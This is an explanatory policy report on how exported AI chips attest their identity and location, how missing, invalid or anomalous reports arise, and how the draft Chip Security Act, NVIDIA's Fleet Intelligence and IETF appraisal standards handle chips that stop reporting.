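# Acting on missing, failed or anomalous AI chip attestations

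## How AI chips report to an overseer, and how reports go wrong

Attestation is a way for a device to prove its identity or state to a distant party. The device measures its own firmware and settings, signs the result with a secret key, and sends it to someone who can check the signature. Manufacturers built this function into recent data-centre chips for artificial intelligence (AI) so that customers could check a machine before trusting it with confidential data. AI policy researchers now propose also using it to check on chips after export. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the restrictions, has no dependable way to follow a chip once it has left the country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls rely on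 someone being able to verify the end user and detect diversion after the sale, but provide no way to do either.

Suppose a data centre abroad holds 1,000 controlled chips, each of which should send a signed report every day, and one morning 40 of them send nothing. The overseer (the exporter, regulator or treaty body that has to respond) must decide what to conclude and what to do. The 40 chips may be in five eight-chip servers behind one failed network switch, or they may be on their way to a buyer that BIS would not have approved. Hardware wear alone is a poor explanation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year among 1,056 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) at a US supercomputing centre. At that rate, four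 or five chips in 1,000 would be replaced over a whole year. But the figure counts only hardware that technicians replaced. It excludes network faults, software faults and power cuts, any of which can stop many chips from reporting at once.

### The attestation sequence

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a general architecture for attestation that covers devices of every kind. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it as an informational document. NVIDIA's manuals give the details for one family of AI chips. The steps below draw on both sources.

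1. The verifier, meaning the party or service that checks reports, sends the chip a fresh random number, or nonce. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives its length as 32 bytes.
2. The chip measures itself: it computes short digests of its firmware and records settings such as whether debugging is on. In a layered design each stage measures the next before starting it, so that code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system.
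3. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that sits on the chip itself.
4. The verifier checks the signature, and then the chain of certificates that ties the chip's key to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's tool expects five certificates in the chain and asks an online service whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the known good measurements that the manufacturer publishes for each version of its driver and firmware.
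6. The verifier issues a verdict, following an appraisal policy (its written rules for turning a report into a verdict).
7. The overseer reads the verdict and decides what to do about it.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator (the company or state body that holds and runs the chips) could record one good report in January and send copies all year while the chip was somewhere else. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft specification, describes two ways to handle the nonce. Either the party that relies on the verdict creates the nonce and gives it to the verifier, or the verifier copies the nonce out of the report so that the relying party can check it. In both cases the nonce has to come from outside the operator's control, because an operator who could predict it could have the chip sign reports in advance.

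NVIDIA runs this kind of check commercially in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service. In November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. According to NVIDIA, a small program on the host computer collects the chip's signed measurements once a day or on demand and sends them to the company's remote attestation service, which compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The program runs on the operator's own machine, so the operator can presumably stop it. Attestation also works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips can send health data through the service but not attestations, so an overseer would never receive a signed report from one, even if the operator had done nothing wrong.

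### Operator, verifier and overseer

Under an export licence, the operator is the foreign data-centre company, and the overseer is BIS or, if BIS makes checking a condition of the licence, the exporter. Avellar and Grunewald list BIS, the exporter, or a BIS-accredited independent auditor as possible verifiers, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. In practice, the chip's manufacturer is likely to do much of the verifier's work, since it issues the certificates and publishes the reference values. Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold several roles, and NVIDIA could end up as manufacturer, exporter and verifier at once, with a commercial interest in favourable verdicts.

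That arrangement would work less well under a treaty, because one government would have to accept verdicts that rely on keys from a company in another government's jurisdiction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible solution in which a secure processor that all parties trust sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and performs the attestation. The operator would then be a company or a state body, the verifier might be a joint technical service, and the overseer would be the treaty body. These roles exist only in proposals, which seldom rely on attestation alone. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four include on-chip verification mechanisms, seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which an inspectorate can demand when it suspects a site.

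In either setting, a report arrives only if the operator cooperates, and many operators would have reason to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that chip users in countries suspected of re-exporting would want to show that they meet their licence conditions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents location reports as evidence owners can offer that they still have their chips. On this view, a report is something the operator submits, much like a tax return, and a missing report means that the operator either could not or would not submit it.

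The route of a report also affects what the overseer can see. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device sends its report to the verifier, receives a verdict, and presents that verdict to the relying party. In their background-check model, the device sends its report to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier. Fleet Intelligence looks closer to the passport model, since NVIDIA presents it as a tool customers use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Under that model, the operator sees a bad verdict before the overseer does. If the operator withholds it, the overseer receives no report instead of a failed one.

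### Ping-based location and the chip registry

A signed report identifies a chip but does not show where it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that GPS signals often fail to get through data-centre walls and that attackers can fake them. Ping-based location verification instead uses a landmark, a trusted server at a known place, which exchanges signals with the chip and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the formula D = 200 × T, where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres. A one-way time of 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km of the landmark, and overlapping circles around several landmarks narrow the area. A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow reply may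 come from distance, congestion, a roundabout route or an operator who is adding delay. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travels 11,050 km to cover the 7,500 km from Moscow to New York. Deliberate delay widens the area in which the chip could be, perhaps to the whole globe, and AI Frontiers treats such a wide area as suspicious in itself. Fast private cable can make a chip seem closer than it is by avoiding the delays of ordinary traffic. A stricter version of the check therefore assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. From trials with real ping times, IAPS estimated that perhaps more than half of these stricter checks would fail for chips that really were close to the landmark. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that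 could help fight chip smuggling*, NVIDIA has built an optional version.

A chip registry records each chip's identifier, owner and approved location. An overseer needs one to notice when a chip fails to report, because attestation gives information only about chips that answer. If 960 chips report from a data centre, the overseer can learn that another 40 are missing only by comparing the reports with a list of 1,000. BIS has no such list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its licence applications and export filings add up past shipments and do not show what is in a building today. Approved data centres in one special programme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules do not require logs. A useful registry would also have to record each chip's status, including whether it is in transit or in storage. Chips can answer a landmark only after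 someone has installed and networked them, so without those entries every new shipment would look like a batch of missing reports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes remote location verification as a possible aid to an audited registry, and it seems right to treat the registry as primary.

### Missing, invalid and anomalous reports

A report is missing if it has not arrived by the deadline. The verifier may be at fault. Intel's Trust Authority service passes GPU reports to NVIDIA's service for checking, and Intel warns that when NVIDIA's service times out or is unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error and no signed result. The chip may also fail to start. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a known firmware issue that, in one operating mode, might make a GPU "fall off the bus during boot", so that the host computer no longer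 detects it. Deliberate causes look the same to the overseer. An operator may block the reports and blame the network (a feigned outage), or smugglers may have taken the chip and be running it with no connection to any landmark.

An invalid report is one that arrives but fails a check of its signature, certificate or freshness. The cause may be innocent or deliberate. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide attributes a bad signature to "corruption, tampering, or a software bug", and a certificate may have expired because nobody renewed it. An operator may also have altered the measurements after the chip signed them, which breaks the signature, or replayed an old report, which carries the wrong nonce. An overseer can tell some of these causes apart with the result of each check, not just the overall pass or fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists these individual results and sorts certificates into valid,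 expired, invalid and revoked, so the overseer can distinguish an overdue renewal from a certificate that the manufacturer has withdrawn.

An anomalous report is authentic but shows an unexpected configuration or location. The cause can be benign. NVIDIA introduced a repair for some Hopper GPUs that permanently switches off faulty memory channels, and the repair changed the measurements that the chips report. Drivers older than a certain version did not recognise the change, so repaired chips failed attestation with measurement-mismatch errors. NVIDIA told customers that these failures did not indicate a security vulnerability and that a newer driver would fix them. However, an operator who installed altered firmware to get round a restriction would also cause a measurement mismatch. Location reports can be ambiguous in the same way. IAPS notes that a chip's usual ping time can shift because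 the data centre has changed its network connections. It can also shift because the operator has moved the chip to another country.

The classes describe what the overseer receives, and one cause can lead to more than one class. A slow attestation service may return no result, or, as Intel also warns, the nonce may expire during the delay, making an otherwise valid report stale.

### Why silence is the hardest case

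An invalid report shows the verifier which check failed. An anomalous report has a valid signature, so the verifier can tell which chip sent it and what differed. A missing report provides no signed content, so the verifier can't tell from its log whether the chip is in a warehouse, has a burnt-out circuit or is in a smuggler's server room. Some proposed safeguards would add another possible cause. In one version of the tamper-proof enclosure for treaty use, the chip destroys itself if someone tries to extract its key, which also stops it from reporting.

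A missing report matters less in the settings for which engineers designed attestation. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank's system that might refuse to deal with a machine not known to be in a good state. If no report arrives, the bank refuses the transaction and is safe whatever the reason for the failure. An overseer of exported chips has no transaction to refuse, and a chip that stops reporting keeps computing. IAPS mentions a remedy, "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location nobody could verify. Use of the chip would then depend on reporting again, but region locking would also shut down chips that failed to report only because of a bad cable.

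The overseer therefore needs evidence from somewhere other than the silent chip to work out why it is silent. One source is the chip's history. IAPS lists both chips that have never reported and chips that have stopped reporting as suspicious, but the overseer should interpret them differently. A chip that has never reported may still be in shipping, while one that reported daily for six months was certainly installed, so anyone who says it is in storage has to explain why someone unplugged it. The overseer can also check which other chips went silent. If chips in other countries stopped reporting in the same hour, the verifier's own service probably failed. If the 40 chips share a rack, a switch or a recent driver update, a local fault becomes more plausible, though an operator who wanted to fake an outage would take care to silence a whole rack. The silence alone shows only that 40 registered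 chips are unaccounted for, which is reason enough to question the operator but not to impose a penalty.

### The verdict, the decision and two kinds of error

Birkholz and colleagues separate the verifier's policy, which governs how a report becomes a verdict, from the relying party's policy, which governs what to do with the verdict. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Any competent verifier with the same report and reference values should reach the same finding, for example that the firmware measurement does not match the reference value. Whether an overseer should ignore the mismatch, ask about it or suspend a licence depends on things that no chip measures, such as the operator's record and the consequences of being wrong.

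The separation also guards against inferring a verdict when none was given. When NVIDIA's attestation service encounters an error, it returns an error code with an empty claim. Some codes indicate a fault in the service, such as an internal server error, and others indicate a fault in the report, such as an invalid signature. An overseer who recorded only "pass" or "not pass" would blame the operator for the service's faults.

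The overseer can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flag on a chip whose operator is complying. A missed violation is a chip that someone has diverted or misused and that the overseer does not flag. Violations can be missed even when no report fails, because a chip can sit in the right building with the right firmware and pass every check while a prohibited customer rents it over the internet. When reports do fail, any rule that reduces one error tends to increase the other. An overseer that flags every chip after one silent day will flag many cable faults. If it waits thirty days, most of those faults will have cleared up, but a smuggler will have had a month to act before the chip is flagged.

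How many false alarms an overseer can tolerate depends on how it responds to a flag. If it emails the operator for an explanation when 40 chips stop reporting, a false alarm takes up an hour of somebody's time, and the reporting deadline can be short. If it locks the chips remotely, a false alarm stops a customer's legitimate work, so the overseer needs much better evidence than missing reports.

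## What laws, company rules and proposals say about chips that stop reporting

When AI chips stop reporting, usually nobody has a duty to explain why. As of early December 2026, no general US rule requires exported AI chips to report their location, so an operator whose chips stop reporting has broken a rule only if its licence or its supplier's terms contain one. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may pass before the end of the year, could create a duty to notify BIS, but its drafts differ on what should trigger that duty. A July 2025 draft would require a licence holder to report when it had "credible information" that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. A missing report alone probably would not meet that standard. A June 2026 amendment would let the Commerce Department require notice whenever a check failed to rule out illegal diversion, which would easily cover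 a missing report.

### The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to March 2026

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and maintained that the technology to implement it already existed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute dated 15 July, moves the deadline for the new requirements from 180 days after enactment to one year. It also requires exported chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which could allow mechanisms that are not on the chip.

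The July draft gives four examples of acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certifications, by a US-headquartered company that controls the chips, that all of them are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- anything else that the Secretary of Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence.

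Whether a chip can fail to report depends on the mechanism used to check it. Of the three specific examples, only the ping-based check involves a signal from the chip itself. If Commerce accepted an inventory every six months instead, a chip could leave the building the day after a count and nothing would be overdue until the next one.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main requirement, which keeps the one-year deadline and calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the deadlines are far too long. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an operator could move incriminating chips off-site, or presumably bring missing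 ones back, before the auditors arrived. The complaint about audits seems right. The word "periodic" allows Commerce to order visits at short notice but doesn't require it to, and an inspection that follows up a missing report is much less useful if the operator knows the date.

### Whether silence counts as "credible information"

The July 2025 draft places the notification duty on any person who has received a licence or other authorisation to export, re-export or transfer a covered chip. That person must "promptly report" to the head of BIS after obtaining credible information that the chip is not at the location given in the licence application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to. Tampering includes efforts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the location check. The draft does not define "credible information"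 or "promptly".

There is a good case that unexplained silence doesn't qualify. The text refers to obtaining information, and a missing report contains none about where the chip is or who has it. All three grounds are positive facts about the chip, and a chip that is silent because of a broken network switch meets none of them. The drafters could have covered silence by adding a fourth ground for chips that nobody can locate. This reading is also more practical, because if licence holders had to notify BIS of every day a chip was silent, the few suspicious cases would be hard to find among the cable faults.

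The opposing argument rests mostly on the tampering ground. An operator who blocks a chip's reports is disabling the location check, and outsiders see only that the reports have stopped. The draft also requires only credible information, which is less than proof. Suppose a chip reported every day for six months and then stopped, its neighbours on the same switch are still reporting, and the operator refuses to explain. The licence holder would then have several facts that together make an innocent fault less likely, even without a signed report to that effect.

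The narrower reading seems better when chips have only stopped reporting, and the broader one when there are also facts like these. On that view, the 40 chips would not require a notice on the first morning. They probably would if a technician found that the operator had set its firewall to block the landmark server, or if the operator would not let anyone see the machines.

A bigger problem is that the draft creates a duty to report credible information but no duty to look for it. A licence holder that never asks why the chips stopped reporting may never have anything to tell BIS. An exporter that sold the servers a year ago might not even receive the chips' reports. The operator probably does know what happened, but it doesn't have to tell BIS under this clause unless it holds its own authorisation.

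BIS's existing rules partly close that gap. Its Export Administration Regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and they allow that awareness to be inferred when a person consciously disregards or wilfully avoids the facts. BIS's "know your customer" guidance builds on this by telling exporters to watch for red flags, such as a buyer who declines routine installation or whose business has no use for the product, and to resolve them before going ahead. Without red flags, an exporter may generally rely on what the customer says.

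That guidance covers upcoming transactions, and a chip that stops reporting was usually delivered some time ago, but the guidance still applies to the operator's next order. If 40 of an operator's chips have not reported for a month and nobody has explained why, an exporter about to ship it another 400 has what looks like a red flag and should ask about the 40 before shipping. The regulations also forbid a company to service an item when it knows that a violation has occurred in connection with it, which could affect repairs. Neither rule requires the exporter to tell BIS about the original 40, so an exporter could respond properly to the red flag by refusing the new order, and BIS might never learn the reason.

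### The June 2026 amendment and "fail to confirm"

In June 2026 Huizenga, a House member from Michigan, proposed adding a chip security section to the annual defence bill. Under *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), Commerce's final rule "may include" a requirement to inform BIS whenever the security mechanisms "fail to confirm" that nobody has illegally diverted a covered chip to a destination of concern. The text has no "credible information" test, and evidence of tampering counts as one such failure.

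The July 2025 draft requires a notice when there is reason to think that a chip has gone astray, whereas the amendment requires one unless there is reason to think that it hasn't. A mechanism that has received nothing from a chip cannot provide that reason, so a long enough outage would lead to a notice whether it was real or feigned. The person reporting would not have to work out which it was.

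The amendment also changes what the mechanism has to show. Under the July 2025 draft, a chip is in the wrong place if it is not at the location given in the licence application. Under the amendment, the mechanism has to show whether the chip has illegally reached a destination of concern, which means a country under a US arms embargo or another that the Secretary names. Suppose a licence covers a data centre in Dublin, and a reply to a landmark there takes 5 milliseconds one way. By the 200-kilometres-per-millisecond formula, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. That rules out China, so the mechanism has shown what the amendment requires. It could not detect that the operator had moved the chip to Manchester, which would be reportable under the July 2025 draft if the licence holder learned of it. The amendment is therefore stricter than the draft about chips that stop reporting, but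 more lenient about chips that move between permitted countries.

Commerce would have to decide when a chip's silence must be reported. The rule would take into account "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism, which reads like a grace period, but the amendment doesn't specify a number of days or an interval between checks. If a chip was confirmed in Dublin on Monday and doesn't report on Tuesday, that counts as a failure to confirm only if the rule requires daily confirmation. If the rule required daily checks and allowed a 14-day grace period, the operator of the 40 silent chips might replace the failed switch on day three and get four of the five servers back. On day 14, the responsible person would notify BIS about the eight chips in the fifth server. With an annual inventory, those eight chips might not be reported until the following year.

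The amendment does not say who the responsible person is. Commerce would have to invite public comment on "the categories of persons subject to this requirement". The candidates presumably include the chip designer, the exporter, the company that resold the servers and the operator. The designer may receive the reports, the exporter has the licence, and the operator can inspect the hardware. If the rule named all of them, Commerce could receive four notices about one broken switch, or none if each assumed that another had sent it.

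The Secretary could also keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current user, and could require information for it from almost anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chip. The July 2025 draft allowed the same kind of record but would have required information only from holders of licences and other authorisations. The record is optional in both texts, which is a weakness because BIS needs one to notice that a chip has stopped reporting. Breaking any rule made under the amendment would violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export control statute, so a company that failed to send BIS a required notice would be liable. The operator of chips that stopped reporting would be liable for the lack of reports only if the rule or its licence also required it to keep the mechanism working.

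Neither text directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, such as the region locking that some researchers have proposed. Under the amendment, the rule "may include" a notification duty, so Commerce could meet its deadline without imposing one. The Secretary could also waive requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and finding, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness.

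### Where the bill stood in December 2026

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures, including the Chip Security Act, into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire (2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the three measures needed, and congressional leaders expected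 to release the text within days, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, but its final wording was not yet public. Faisal says it would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If that is accurate, Commerce would still choose between a mechanism that can stop reporting and one that cannot. It is less clear which trigger for notifying BIS will be in the final text. If Congress keeps the amendment's timetable and the bill becomes law in December 2026, Commerce would report to Congress on possible mechanisms by about July 2027, propose regulations by about September and issue a final rule by December 2027. Commerce would have only 60 days between the report and the proposed regulations to work out what counts as a reasonable time to repair a chip's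 reporting.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement

NVIDIA has acted ahead of Congress, announcing its Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Scott's committee. The service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the company said it would continue to visit customer sites after shipment to check that products were in the right place. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service judges location from server telemetry and communications delays, so it appears to combine a form of ping-based location verification with other data.

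The announcement makes using the tool compulsory but states no consequence if a chip stops reporting. Its passage on Fleet Intelligence sets no deadline for a report, no number of days after which NVIDIA will follow up on a missing one, and no penalty for an operator that installs the program and later switches it off. It also doesn't commit NVIDIA to telling BIS when a chip stops reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, writes that the records are used in BIS audits. If BIS sees them only during audits, a chip could stop reporting months before the agency knew.

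In his opening statement at the Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott raised smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access, but not chips that stop reporting. He also asked whether companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

NVIDIA has commercial ways to respond when chips stop reporting. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported in early November that computing providers in the region must register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. NVIDIA could presumably withdraw that status. It also controls who gets scarce chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report in The Information that NVIDIA demands neoclouds'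 customer lists before allocating any GPUs, and that it can take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. In principle, it could also take back chips that stop reporting. But both reports describe conditions for obtaining chips or status, not penalties for failing to report. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to fear losing access to new ones.

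A company rule has a clear advantage over the bill because it can apply to customers now. But it leaves the decision to a supplier that would be investigating its own customers. If NVIDIA decided that an important customer's outage looked innocent, neither BIS nor anyone else would have a published standard for judging whether NVIDIA had waited too long.

### Whether the remote-access rule changes anything

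In November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, and NVIDIA says it is applying the rule worldwide. According to Faisal, overseas data centres now need a US licence if they supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

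In both accounts the rule governs who needs a licence, and neither mentions a duty to disclose that a chip has stopped reporting. The rule affects such chips indirectly, because more exports will need licences and BIS can attach conditions to a licence. BIS could therefore require regular reports from chips in those five countries without waiting for Congress. More companies would also hold licences, so if the final Chip Security Act kept the July 2025 wording, more companies would have to notify BIS when they had credible information.

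Chips that stop reporting also make the 12-million-point limit harder to check. If an operator declares that its data centre is just under the limit, an auditor needs to know what all the chips there are doing, and 40 that no longer report could be serving anyone. Restoring their reports would only partly help, because location reports don't show who is renting the chips.

### Proposals to make one party responsible

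The IAPS list of suspicious behaviour, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne drew up in 2024, included chips that had stopped reporting. The list is now mainly of historical interest because it predates both the bill and Fleet Intelligence. Unlike the July 2025 draft, however, it treats silence as a reason to look into a chip even if nobody has evidence of a wrong location. Suspicion is a sensible standard for starting an inquiry, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for carrying one out.

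*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, verifying its location, and reporting when it is somewhere else, even if the chip changes hands several times. The entity could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Separately, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

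CSET's plan would fix much of what is wrong with the duty in the July 2025 draft. Suppose an exporter sells a server to a reseller, which sells it to a data centre, which later sells it to another. Under the July 2025 draft, the original licence holder may have heard nothing about the chip for two years by the time the chip stops reporting. Under CSET's plan, the responsible entity would have tracked it through each sale. The entity's duty to report applies when a chip is outside its intended location, and a chip that stops reporting may well be where it should be. But the entity would also have to verify the chip's location, and a missing report would mean it had failed to do so, which it would be responsible for dealing with.

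Having an independent party run the landmark servers would also help determine whether the verifier is at fault. That party would know whether a server was working on the day the reports stopped, and it has no customer to protect. It might not want to admit its own downtime, so BIS would want certification to include access to the server logs.

The chip's designer is probably the easiest of the three candidates to appoint, but also the hardest to trust. NVIDIA already receives reports from over 100,000 GPUs, but it has a conflict of interest because it wants to sell more of them. BIS has no such conflict, but it would have to build and maintain a registry. CSET proposes a testing period in which each responsible entity chooses its own method, after which BIS would decide whether to mandate one. "Stopped reporting" would mean something different under each method during testing, but BIS would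 learn how often chips fail to report for innocent reasons before it wrote a deadline into a rule.

### Objections to a mandate

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, has since disputed this. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

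Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself. Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence, because a company that collects reports from more than 100,000 GPUs can hardly claim that doing so is infeasible. But most of those GPUs have belonged to customers who chose to install the tool, and the industry's objection is stronger for operators who don't want to be found. CSET takes a middle position, judging location verification deployable at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and useful for generating leads, but warning that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

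The objection matters more if Congress chooses a "fail to confirm" test than if it chooses a "credible information" test. Under a "credible information" test, a failed check creates no duty by itself, so an unreliable mechanism mostly wastes effort. Under a "fail to confirm" test, each failure that outlasts the grace period leads to a notice to BIS. If one GPU in a thousand had such a failure in a given month, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 notices for BIS to read that month. The industry therefore has a fair argument for a generous grace period and for a trial before the duty begins. The argument is weaker against having any duty, because the amendment limits Commerce to techniques feasible when the bill becomes law and does not direct it to require physical changes to the hardware.

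Companies that sell the chips worry more about delay. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was talking about the remote-access rule, but a reporting mandate could add to that burden. He also said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval for GPUs. The bill's drafters seem to have had a similar exchange in mind, since both the July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment would have Commerce consider easing export rules for chips that have security mechanisms. If operators get easier approval in return for reporting, an overseer can return them to the ordinary, slower process when reports stop without explanation, and keep them there until the reports resume. This is a mild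 response, and it requires no proof of smuggling.

Some countries restrict what data companies may send abroad, so an operator's own government could forbid the reports that its US licence requires. Better engineering would not remove this conflict. Huizenga's amendment directs Commerce to propose how its regulations could apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws. Such an operator might follow its lawyers' advice and stop reporting while every chip is still in its rack. BIS would then need another way to check the chips, such as an on-site inventory, and would do better to arrange it before the reports stopped.

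## Appraisal policies that turn a report into a verdict

Whichever trigger Congress chooses for notifying BIS, someone will have to write an appraisal policy that defines which chip reports are good enough. The IETF's documents show what a policy can express for devices in general, and manuals from NVIDIA and Intel show how working services grade faults. NVIDIA's checks run on AI chips, but Intel's run on ordinary processors and so apply to AI chips only by analogy. Both companies designed their checks to protect customers' data, and a policy for exported chips has to differ from theirs in several places.

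### Two policies with two owners

Birkholz and colleagues call the verifier's policy the "appraisal policy for evidence" and the policy of the relying party, here the overseer, the "appraisal policy for attestation results". Either policy can require a value to match a reference value exactly, fall within a numeric range, belong to an approved set, or be consistent with other values in the report.

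For exported chips, the approved set matters most. Birkholz and colleagues warn against relying only on a policy that treats all of a manufacturer's devices alike when deciding which of them to authorise. For example, a company may want to admit its own laptops to its network, but not every healthy laptop of the same make. A smuggled GPU running the right firmware is also healthy, so a policy that checks only firmware will pass it. The policy must therefore also check the chip's identifier against the registry.

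It also matters who writes the policy. Intel (2024) offers an appraisal engine that uses a platform policy for the hardware and an identity policy for the software running on it. Intel expects the platform's owner, such as a cloud provider, to write the platform policy. With exported chips, the cloud provider is the operator, so this would let the operator write the rules for judging its own machines. Intel's engine partly addresses this problem, because the policy's author signs it and others can audit which policy the engine applied. An overseer could sign its own policy and reject any verdict based on a different one.

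Birkholz and colleagues recommend some confidentiality for appraisal policies, since an attacker who knows them may learn about the defences. An overseer can follow that advice only in part, because operators have to know their reporting deadlines and which firmware versions are acceptable. The overseer can still withhold which cross-checks would lead it to suspect a faked outage.

### Four tiers of verdict

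*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft known as AR4SI, proposes a verdict more detailed than pass or fail. The verifier grades up to eight aspects of a device separately, giving each a numeric code. The May 2026 version expired on 19 November, so the draft reflects what some engineers think a verdict should contain, not an agreed standard.

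| Tier | Standard codes | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | The verifier makes no assertion | −1: the verifier malfunctioned |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier vouches for this aspect | 2, for hardware: genuine and supported |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier has a reservation | 32, for hardware: genuine, but with known vulnerabilities |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy | 99: a cryptographic check of the report failed |

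If more than one code fits, the verifier must choose from the worst tier that applies. Genuine firmware with a known vulnerability therefore gets a warning. Voit and colleagues suggest that the relying party should accept a device if every mandatory aspect is affirming and no disqualifying aspect is contraindicated. Each relying party decides which aspects are mandatory.

The "none" tier is probably the most useful to an overseer, because it separates cases where the verifier could not reach a judgment from cases where it found a problem. Code 0 means the report contained too little to judge, code 1 means it contained something the verifier could not evaluate, and code −1 means the fault was in the verifier. The distinction would also matter under the Chip Security Act. A verdict of "none" would probably meet only the June 2026 amendment's test, while a contraindicated verdict on a chip's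 identity could well also meet the July 2025 draft's test.

The eight aspects cover the device's identity, configuration, running code, files, hardware, memory protection, storage protection and outside data, but not its location. A verifier could report an unexpected location only by adding its own aspect. The draft allows such extensions, but two verifiers might define theirs differently.

### How NVIDIA grades a GPU's report

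NVIDIA's attestation service returns a verdict with an overall result of true or false, rather than a tier, and a list of the separate checks behind it. NVIDIA runs the service inside a protected, attested environment and has it sign each verdict, so an overseer can check that nobody altered the verdict on the way.

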